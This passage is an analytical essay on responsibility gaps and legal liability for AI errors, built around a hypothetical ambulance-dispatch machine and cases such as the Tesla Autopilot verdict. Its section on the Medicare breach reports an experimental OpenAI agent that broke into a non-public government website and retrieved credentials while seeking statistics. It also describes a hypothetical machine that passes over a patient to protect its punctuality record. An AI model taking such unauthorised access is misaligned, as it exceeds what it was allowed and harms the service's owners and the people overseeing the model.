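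Da Silva quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who uses the same disaster to illustrate a gap. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual whose fault was serious enough to justify what might seem a fitting penalty.

Pettit's interpretation assumes that the faults should add up to something as serious as the disaster, but it is hard to see why they must. Small mistakes can combine to kill many people, though each is still a small mistake. The dead woman's family might identify everyone who was to blame and still feel that the total blame was too little. That is understandable, but it doesn't show that anyone else was to blame.

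When several people could catch an error, each may assume that someone else is checking. A call centre can reduce this risk by writing down, before it releases the machine, who tests for seasonal changes, who reads the audits and who can switch the machine off.

### Whether gaps are new and whether they matter

Responsibility gaps can arise without any computers. Da Silva discusses a committee in which a majority vote on each of several questions leads to a decision that no member supports. Three officials could release the dispatching machine in this way, if their rule is to release it when a majority answers "yes" to each of three questions:

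| | Accurate enough? | Secure enough? | Staff ready? | Would release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule requires them to release the machine, although all three think it isn't ready. If it kills someone because of an untrained supervisor, each can point to a voting record against the release. They may still be to blame for adopting the rule, or for keeping quiet when it gave a result none of them wanted.

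Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that responsibility gaps exist but aren't a moral problem, and that AI raises no new kind of concern about responsibility. Peter Königs had questioned in 2022 whether anyone had clearly shown when gaps occur or why they should worry people. Learning machines may make these gaps more frequent, but that would be a difference of degree.

Lauwaert and Oimann also doubt that a responsibility gap would be a moral tragedy. They consider two purposes of holding people responsible: preventing further harm and affirming the victim's dignity. Engineers can often prevent further harm by repairing the machine, without punishing anyone, and a funeral can affirm that the victim's life mattered.

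Repairing a machine deals with an error that has already happened, while fear of blame gives developers a reason to look for the next one. A responsibility gap exists only when everyone took enough care, so it doesn't protect careless developers if investigators can tell them apart from careful ones. Investigators often can't do this when the software is opaque and the developer keeps poor records. The real danger may therefore be that careless people falsely claim that there is a gap.

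The comparison with a funeral is weak, because a murder victim's funeral does not make a trial unnecessary. The family needs to know whether somebody wronged her, and an honest finding that nobody did would answer that question. Blaming an innocent person to comfort the family would be unjust to that person.

Sparrow would avoid the gap by not using the machine. That might be right for a weapon whose purpose is to kill. For ambulance dispatch, it would mean keeping human dispatchers who make more errors, so some people would die in order that someone could be blamed for the errors.

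### Gaps in explanation and understanding

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that talk of a single gap is too simple. Da Silva lists the four that they distinguish, each of which could occur at the call centre:

- A *culpability gap*: nobody is to blame for the woman's death.
- A *moral accountability gap*: people become less able to reflect on their own behaviour and explain that of others. The supervisor can't tell a colleague why she trusted the machine's ranking.
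- A *public accountability gap*: people can't get reasons for decisions. The council asks why the call came last, and no official can say.
- An *active responsibility gap*: people don't understand how their own actions relate to the machine's. The engineer who switched on learning never realised that it could remove safety questions.

Da Silva worries that grouping these gaps together causes confusion, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The council might learn what went wrong from a record of every question the machine asks, but the record wouldn't make anyone culpable. Distinguishing the gaps still helps, because it shows that the city can give the family much of what they want even if it can't name a culprit. The active responsibility gap is the most useful one to close, because an engineer who understands what learning can do might prevent the death.

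### Accepting responsibility without being at fault

People sometimes take responsibility for things that weren't their fault. A mother whose small son breaks a neighbour's window may apologise and arrange the repair, although she was watching him as carefully as anyone could. Trystan Goetze argues that designers of autonomous systems can take responsibility in a similar way, because they are "morally entangled" with what the systems do.

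The developer could tell the family what happened, apologise and check whether its other customers' machines had dropped the same question. This would give the family much more than a declaration that nobody was at fault. But if taking responsibility is optional, the least considerate developers will decline. The proposal works only if developers have a duty to take responsibility, which seems fair when they chose to create the risk and profit from it. Even then, a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would be wrong to say it was to blame.

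Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, extends responsibility to many more people. She draws on Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares responsibility for discovering problems and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. She also uses Iris Marion Young's view that people who contribute to an unjust structure, or benefit from it, share responsibility for changing it. Even its victims have some responsibility, though how much depends on their position and power.

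Suppose the machine learned mostly from calls made in new flats with electric heating, so it serves tenants with old boilers badly. On Buddeberg's account, the council, the developer and the residents should all help find and correct this. The tenants may be the first to notice, but they would need support from people with more influence.

Shared responsibility of this kind mainly concerns what people should do in the future. The dead woman's family can't use it to work out whom to blame, and Buddeberg doesn't offer it as a replacement for individual responsibility. A developer that had skipped its tests couldn't defend itself by saying the whole town was responsible for noticing.

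### The nearest human

Cities often try to avoid a gap in responsibility by having a human approve the machine's decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has warned that this can create a "moral crumple zone", a term taken from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for something they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

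Suppose the city requires a supervisor to approve every dispatch, and a storm brings in 400 calls in an hour, leaving her nine seconds for each. She approves the decision to pass over the woman with the headache, and the woman dies. Newspapers blame the supervisor because her name is on the record.

According to Buddeberg, a human can oversee a machine only if its decisions are comprehensible and the overseer knows how it works, can consider the moral and legal aspects of each case, and has enough time to do so. Nine seconds isn't enough for most of this. If the supervisor was paying attention and approved a recommendation that looked reasonable, she has a good excuse, and the manager who decided that nine seconds was enough is a better candidate for blame.

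Giving a human operator more time to check a machine's decisions might make the machine pointless. Matthias notes that nobody would need a program that diagnoses cancer in places without an experienced pathologist if a pathologist could check every result. Sparrow similarly argues that battles may become too fast for a human operator to be of any use.

The city could instead have the supervisor review only uncertain calls and let her stop the machine if she sees a pattern of errors. She would then have real control over part of its work and could fairly take the blame for that part. The mock jurors moved a machine's share of the fault to its user once they learned that the machine couldn't bear any, which suggests that the limits of her responsibility need to be clear before anything goes wrong.

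### If the machine is a moral agent

If the dispatching machine is a full moral agent, the woman's death may leave no responsibility gap, because the machine itself could be to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann would agree only if the machine could feel something, because they think there is no point in holding an agent responsible if other people's reactions can't affect it. But they don't dismiss the possibility that a machine could feel. They imagine a scientist who gradually replaces all of someone's neurons with microchips that do the same work, and they ask whether it would still be nonsense to claim that robots might one day feel pain.

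On Sparrow's principle, a machine that acted on its own ends would take over all responsibility from its makers. Responsibility doesn't work this way among humans. When someone hires a killer, the killer acts freely and is fully to blame for the murder, but so is the person who hired him. Blame doesn't have to be divided between them, even though courts may have to divide compensation into shares that add up to 100%.

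The example of parents seems to support Sparrow's principle, because parents usually aren't to blame for what their adult children do. But this may be due to other changes as a child grows up. Her parents gradually lose control over her and become less able to predict what she will do, and she has years to question what they taught her. A father who knows that his adult son is violent and lends him a gun shares the blame for what the son does with it, even though the son is a moral agent.

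Developers usually keep much more control than parents do. They choose a machine's values, test it on thousands of cases, and can often update or withdraw it after the sale. A developer would be more like the parent of an adult if it had handed over the machine years ago and no longer had access to it, and if the machine had since revised its values for its own reasons.

Blame in the case of the machine that passed over a man with chest pain to protect its punctuality record therefore depends on what the developer did and whether the machine could have reconsidered. If the developer saw this behaviour in tests and released the machine anyway, and the machine could have reconsidered, both are fully to blame. If the developer was careful and the machine later came to prioritise punctuality despite good objections, the machine is to blame and the developer owes at most an explanation. But if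 the developer made that priority impossible to give up, the machine has the kind of excuse that manipulation arguments describe, and the developer is to blame.

Buddeberg lists AI with agency and responsibility among the things that people can't or shouldn't want, though she thinks the public should debate such limits.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria.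 The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had difficulty finding them and got into a non-public part of the service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it had no customer to share responsibility with. Nobody there had authorised the breach, so in Matthias's sense the company lacked control over this act. But it had chosen the task and run the model without its usual safeguards. It has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. It could presumably have done at least some of this before June.

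Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, controlled the website's security, which had a weakness. Australia's deputy prime minister said that the agent had "scaled the fence", according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The weakness is a reason for the agency to improve its security, but it doesn't excuse whoever deployed the agent.

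It is harder to say what OpenAI could have foreseen. OpenAI discovered the breach in a review that began after its agents had hacked into another technology company, Hugging Face. That hack came to light in July, so it doesn't show what OpenAI should have expected in June. But researchers had already described tests in which models broke obvious rules. A model with a difficult question, internet access and reduced safeguards might well do something unauthorised, even if nobody could predict which website it would choose. By Lauwaert and Oimann's standard, this is enough for responsibility. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on how easily it could have prevented the breach.

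The duty to disclose the breach is a simpler matter. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach.
- On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
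- On 15 September, they confirmed that the website had a weakness.

The prime minister's office and several national cyber security bodies learned of the incident nine days after the email, so Services Australia should explain how it passed on the warning. But OpenAI had known about the incident for about four weeks before it told anyone at the agency, and no unpredictable machine caused that delay. People at the company had both the knowledge and the control that responsibility requires.

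An early report of a breach can be inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to Gibson's account of the later statement, the model had retrieved credentials. This risk is a reason to correct a first report promptly, not to delay it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made the same point when he told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Kwon promised immediate notification in future and supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

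OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. The company thus took responsibility for what its model did, as Goetze recommends, although Kwon described the breaches as accidental. A human researcher who broke into a government website to find out about spending on skin medicines would be to blame, so the case could have left a responsibility gap if nobody else had been responsible. But somebody was responsible for at least the delay, because people decided to wait. The company's apology doesn't identify them, but an inquiry could ask for their names.

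## How the law divides liability for a machine's errors

A court can order someone to pay for a machine's error without deciding who, if anyone, deserves blame for it. But the one who pays has to be a person or a company. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, an AI system is not a legal person in American law, so nobody can sue it and it can't compensate a victim.

The dispatching machine described earlier learned over the summer to stop asking callers with headaches whether anyone else at home felt ill. A woman then died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Her family could bring a claim under three forms of liability, each with a different standard.

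### Three forms of liability

In *negligence*, defendants are liable if they failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* describes that state's version, under which people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves. This standard applies to people, so the machine's mistake is only evidence of whether they took care. A court would ask whether the developer tested the machine on winter calls and whether the call centre checked its work. The family would get no damages if everyone had taken reasonable care.

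Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was careful. This standard applies to the machine, but mainly to its design. A machine that occasionally misjudges a call isn't necessarily defective, because no design is perfect, but one that omits a safety question every summer probably is.

Under *employer-style liability*, which lawyers call vicarious liability, an employer pays when an employee carelessly harms someone at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee well. A machine isn't an employee, so courts would have to extend the rule by analogy, as some legal scholars suggest. They would ask whether a careful human dispatcher would have kept asking the question. This is the closest legal counterpart to the parity claim, since the court would judge the machine's act by the human standard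 and make the call centre pay for the harm.

### Abbott's proposal

The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed in 2018 that courts also use the human standard to decide when a machine's maker is liable. A maker that could show its machine was generally safer than a reasonable person would pay only when a human who had done the same thing would have been negligent. A maker that could not show this would face strict liability.

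Abbott worries that strict liability could discourage people from adopting safer machines. Suppose each misdirected ambulance leads to one death, and compensation is $1 million per death. In 10,000 difficult cases, human dispatchers misdirect 200 ambulances, and 60 of those errors are negligent, so the call centre pays $60 million. A machine misdirects 100, but if courts blame a defect every time, its developer pays $100 million and raises the machine's price to match. Switching to the machine would save 100 lives but cost $40 million more in compensation. If only 30 of the machine's errors would have been negligent in a human, Abbott's rule would cut the developer's bill to $30 million.

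The example exaggerates the problem, because courts don't treat every error as a defect. Abbott's rule would also leave the families of the other 70 patients without compensation, and it would give developers less reason to remove errors that a machine could avoid but a human couldn't.

Abbott expects the standard to rise eventually. Once machines are usually safer than people, he would have courts judge people by what a reasonable machine would have done. A human dispatcher could then be negligent for failing to read two medical records in ten seconds. It would be unfair to blame the dispatcher morally, but the law already separates negligence from moral blame. English courts hold learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver, although learners can't yet meet it.

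### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict product liability to software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it.

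A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product. If the product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it, which could well matter for a machine that sends ambulances.

Victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be almost impossible for a family with no access to the software, so the directive helps them in several ways:

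- If the family's claim is plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the machine broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The developer can try to rebut each presumption. The second connects permission standards with liability. Once the AI Act's requirements for dispatching systems apply, a developer that ignores a relevant obligation will find it harder to defend itself in court.

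The directive also covers machines that change after the sale, which were Matthias's main concern. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later, but not if the defect is due to software still within its control, which includes any software it can supply updates for. The developer of the dispatching machine therefore couldn't escape liability by saying that the software was fine when it was sold. It would have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

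None of this helps the family sue the call centre for using the machine carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and such claims still depend on each country's law.

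### American laws and proposals

California has removed one defence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that learning systems can behave unpredictably, and that courts may therefore struggle to apply concepts such as foreseeability and blameworthiness. Matthias made much the same argument for a responsibility gap.

Under the resulting law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. A developer's argument that nobody could have known what the machine would do may often amount to the barred claim that it acted by itself.

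The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* divides liability between the developer and deployer of an automated system according to their relative fault, but only in claims of unlawful discrimination where the system materially influenced a "consequential decision" about someone. The developer isn't liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer hadn't intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. Neither company can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

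Members of Congress have proposed broader rules, but none is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). It seems to fit cases like the Medicare breach, in which a model did something to an outsider that its developer hadn't authorised. Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the CLAIM Act, would remove some of the obstacles to third parties suing AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

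The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a stricter model bill for US states. Victims of catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models could claim compensation without proving negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they had been careful. The bill wouldn't cover smaller harms, such as those caused by a single misdirected ambulance.

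### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts sometimes have to divide liability between a machine's maker and the person who was supposed to be watching it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were beside a parked car. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

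The plaintiffs in the trial over Tesla's Autopilot, which is not an artificial moral agent, argued that its design was defective. Whether it drove as well as a human was not the main issue. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes their two main complaints: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and it did too little to keep them attentive.

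Florida courts have two tests for a defect, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026): whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so that omitting it made the product unsafe. Tesla (2025) argued in a court filing that the driver, McGee, had alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and the company argued that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019.

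In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million and McGee's about $86.4 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant, and Reuters (2025) reports that he won't pay his share. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million.

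McGee's large share of the fault isn't a clear case of a moral crumple zone, because he had real control over the car. He admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. But drivers often stop paying attention when a machine does most of the driving, and a manufacturer can design for that. It makes sense that McGee and the manufacturer both bore some of the fault.

The rule for dividing liability matters as much as the percentages. Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. Under *joint and several liability*, which lets victims collect the whole amount from any one defendant, Tesla might have had to pay up to $129 million. The European directive has a similar effect, because a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can. Marquette University Law School notes that in a more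 typical case, where the driver sues Tesla, the same percentages would leave the driver with nothing in most US states.

Compensation required only a defect or an inadequate warning, but punitive damages require something much closer to moral blame. Tesla argues that Florida law demands "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter" and that its conduct came nowhere near this. If a court won't cancel the punitive damages, the company wants it to reduce them. It also considers the compensation excessive and wants the $129 million cut to $69 million. These arguments could change the total a great deal:

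| Possible outcome | Tesla's share of compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| Compensation cut to $69m, no punitive damages | $22.8m | – | $22.8m |
| Tesla not liable | – | – | – |

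In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending.

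The Chamber warns that verdicts like this will make manufacturers abandon new safety features. That worry is reasonable for the punitive damages, which are nearly five times the compensation Tesla owes. It is a weaker objection to the $42.6 million in compensation, because a company that pays for a third of the harm is hardly insuring the public against reckless drivers.

### The dispatcher's error under each rule

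Liability for the woman's death depends heavily on which rule applies. The table omits the partial immunity from lawsuits that many public emergency services have.

| Rule | What would decide the claim | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the developer or the call centre was careless | Whoever was careless, or nobody |
| EU product liability | Whether people were entitled to expect a machine that kept asking the question | The developer, even if careful |
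| Employer-style liability | Whether a careful human would have kept asking | The call centre, even if careful |
| Abbott's proposal, if the machine is safer than people | Whether a careful human would have kept asking | The developer |
| California's law | Negligence or a defect, with no defence that the machine acted autonomously | Whoever is liable under those rules |
| Colorado's law | Whether the decision was discriminatory | Nobody, unless it was |
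| SAFE AI Act draft | Whether this was an unintended action against a third party | Perhaps the developer |

If the developer had skipped its winter tests, the family would have a good claim under most of these rules. A negligence claim would fail if everyone had been careful, but a claim for a defective product or under employer-style liability could still succeed. The family could therefore get compensation even if there was a responsibility gap and nobody deserved blame.

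Even under strict liability, victims may not be compensated, because the European directive gives the developer a defence if nobody could have discovered the fault. The directive lets countries set up schemes to compensate victims when no one is liable, preferably without public money, but it doesn't require them to.

The family of the man whose heart attack sounded like indigestion would probably get no compensation in either town. A careful human would have made the same decision, so negligence and employer-style liability wouldn't help them. A product liability claim might succeed only if people were entitled to expect the machine to do better, for example by checking his medical records.

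Colorado's law would matter more if the machine gave less weight to callers with certain accents. If dispatching an ambulance counts as a consequential decision and the bias amounts to unlawful discrimination, a court would compare the developer's fault with the call centre's. The developer might have trained the machine on biased calls, and the call centre might have ignored complaints.

### Making the machine a legal person

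A simpler arrangement might be to let the family sue the machine itself. That would require legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own money and the duty to pay debts. Personhood doesn't require a mind, since companies have it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a law.

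The main advantage would be convenience. Ten companies might have supplied the machine's model, data, updates and maintenance, and some might have gone out of business. If all of them had paid into a fund that belonged to the machine, the family could claim from the fund without finding out which company made the mistake.

The main worry is that the machine would shield its makers from liability. Suppose the developer puts $1 million into the machine's fund and the family's loss is $5 million. If the family can sue only the machine, $4 million of their loss goes uncompensated. The developer could limit its liability this way for each machine it sold, and it would have less reason to test them because it would never pay more than the fund.

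Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the developer liable for the rest, or by requiring a much larger fund. But compulsory insurance would achieve the same thing without making the machine a legal person, just as car insurance already compensates injured cyclists.

The case for legal personhood is stronger if the machine is a full moral agent. If it was to blame for passing over the man with chest pain, it might owe his family compensation, as a human wrongdoer would, but it could pay only if it had wages or property. A conscious machine could also fairly object to being made a legal person only so that people could sue it, with duties but none of the usual rights.

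Even if a machine became a legal person, courts wouldn't have to release anyone else from liability. When a human dispatcher carelessly causes a death, the family can often sue both the dispatcher and the employer, and they usually pursue the employer because it has more money. Lawmakers could likewise make the machine a defendant without removing the developer or the call centre.
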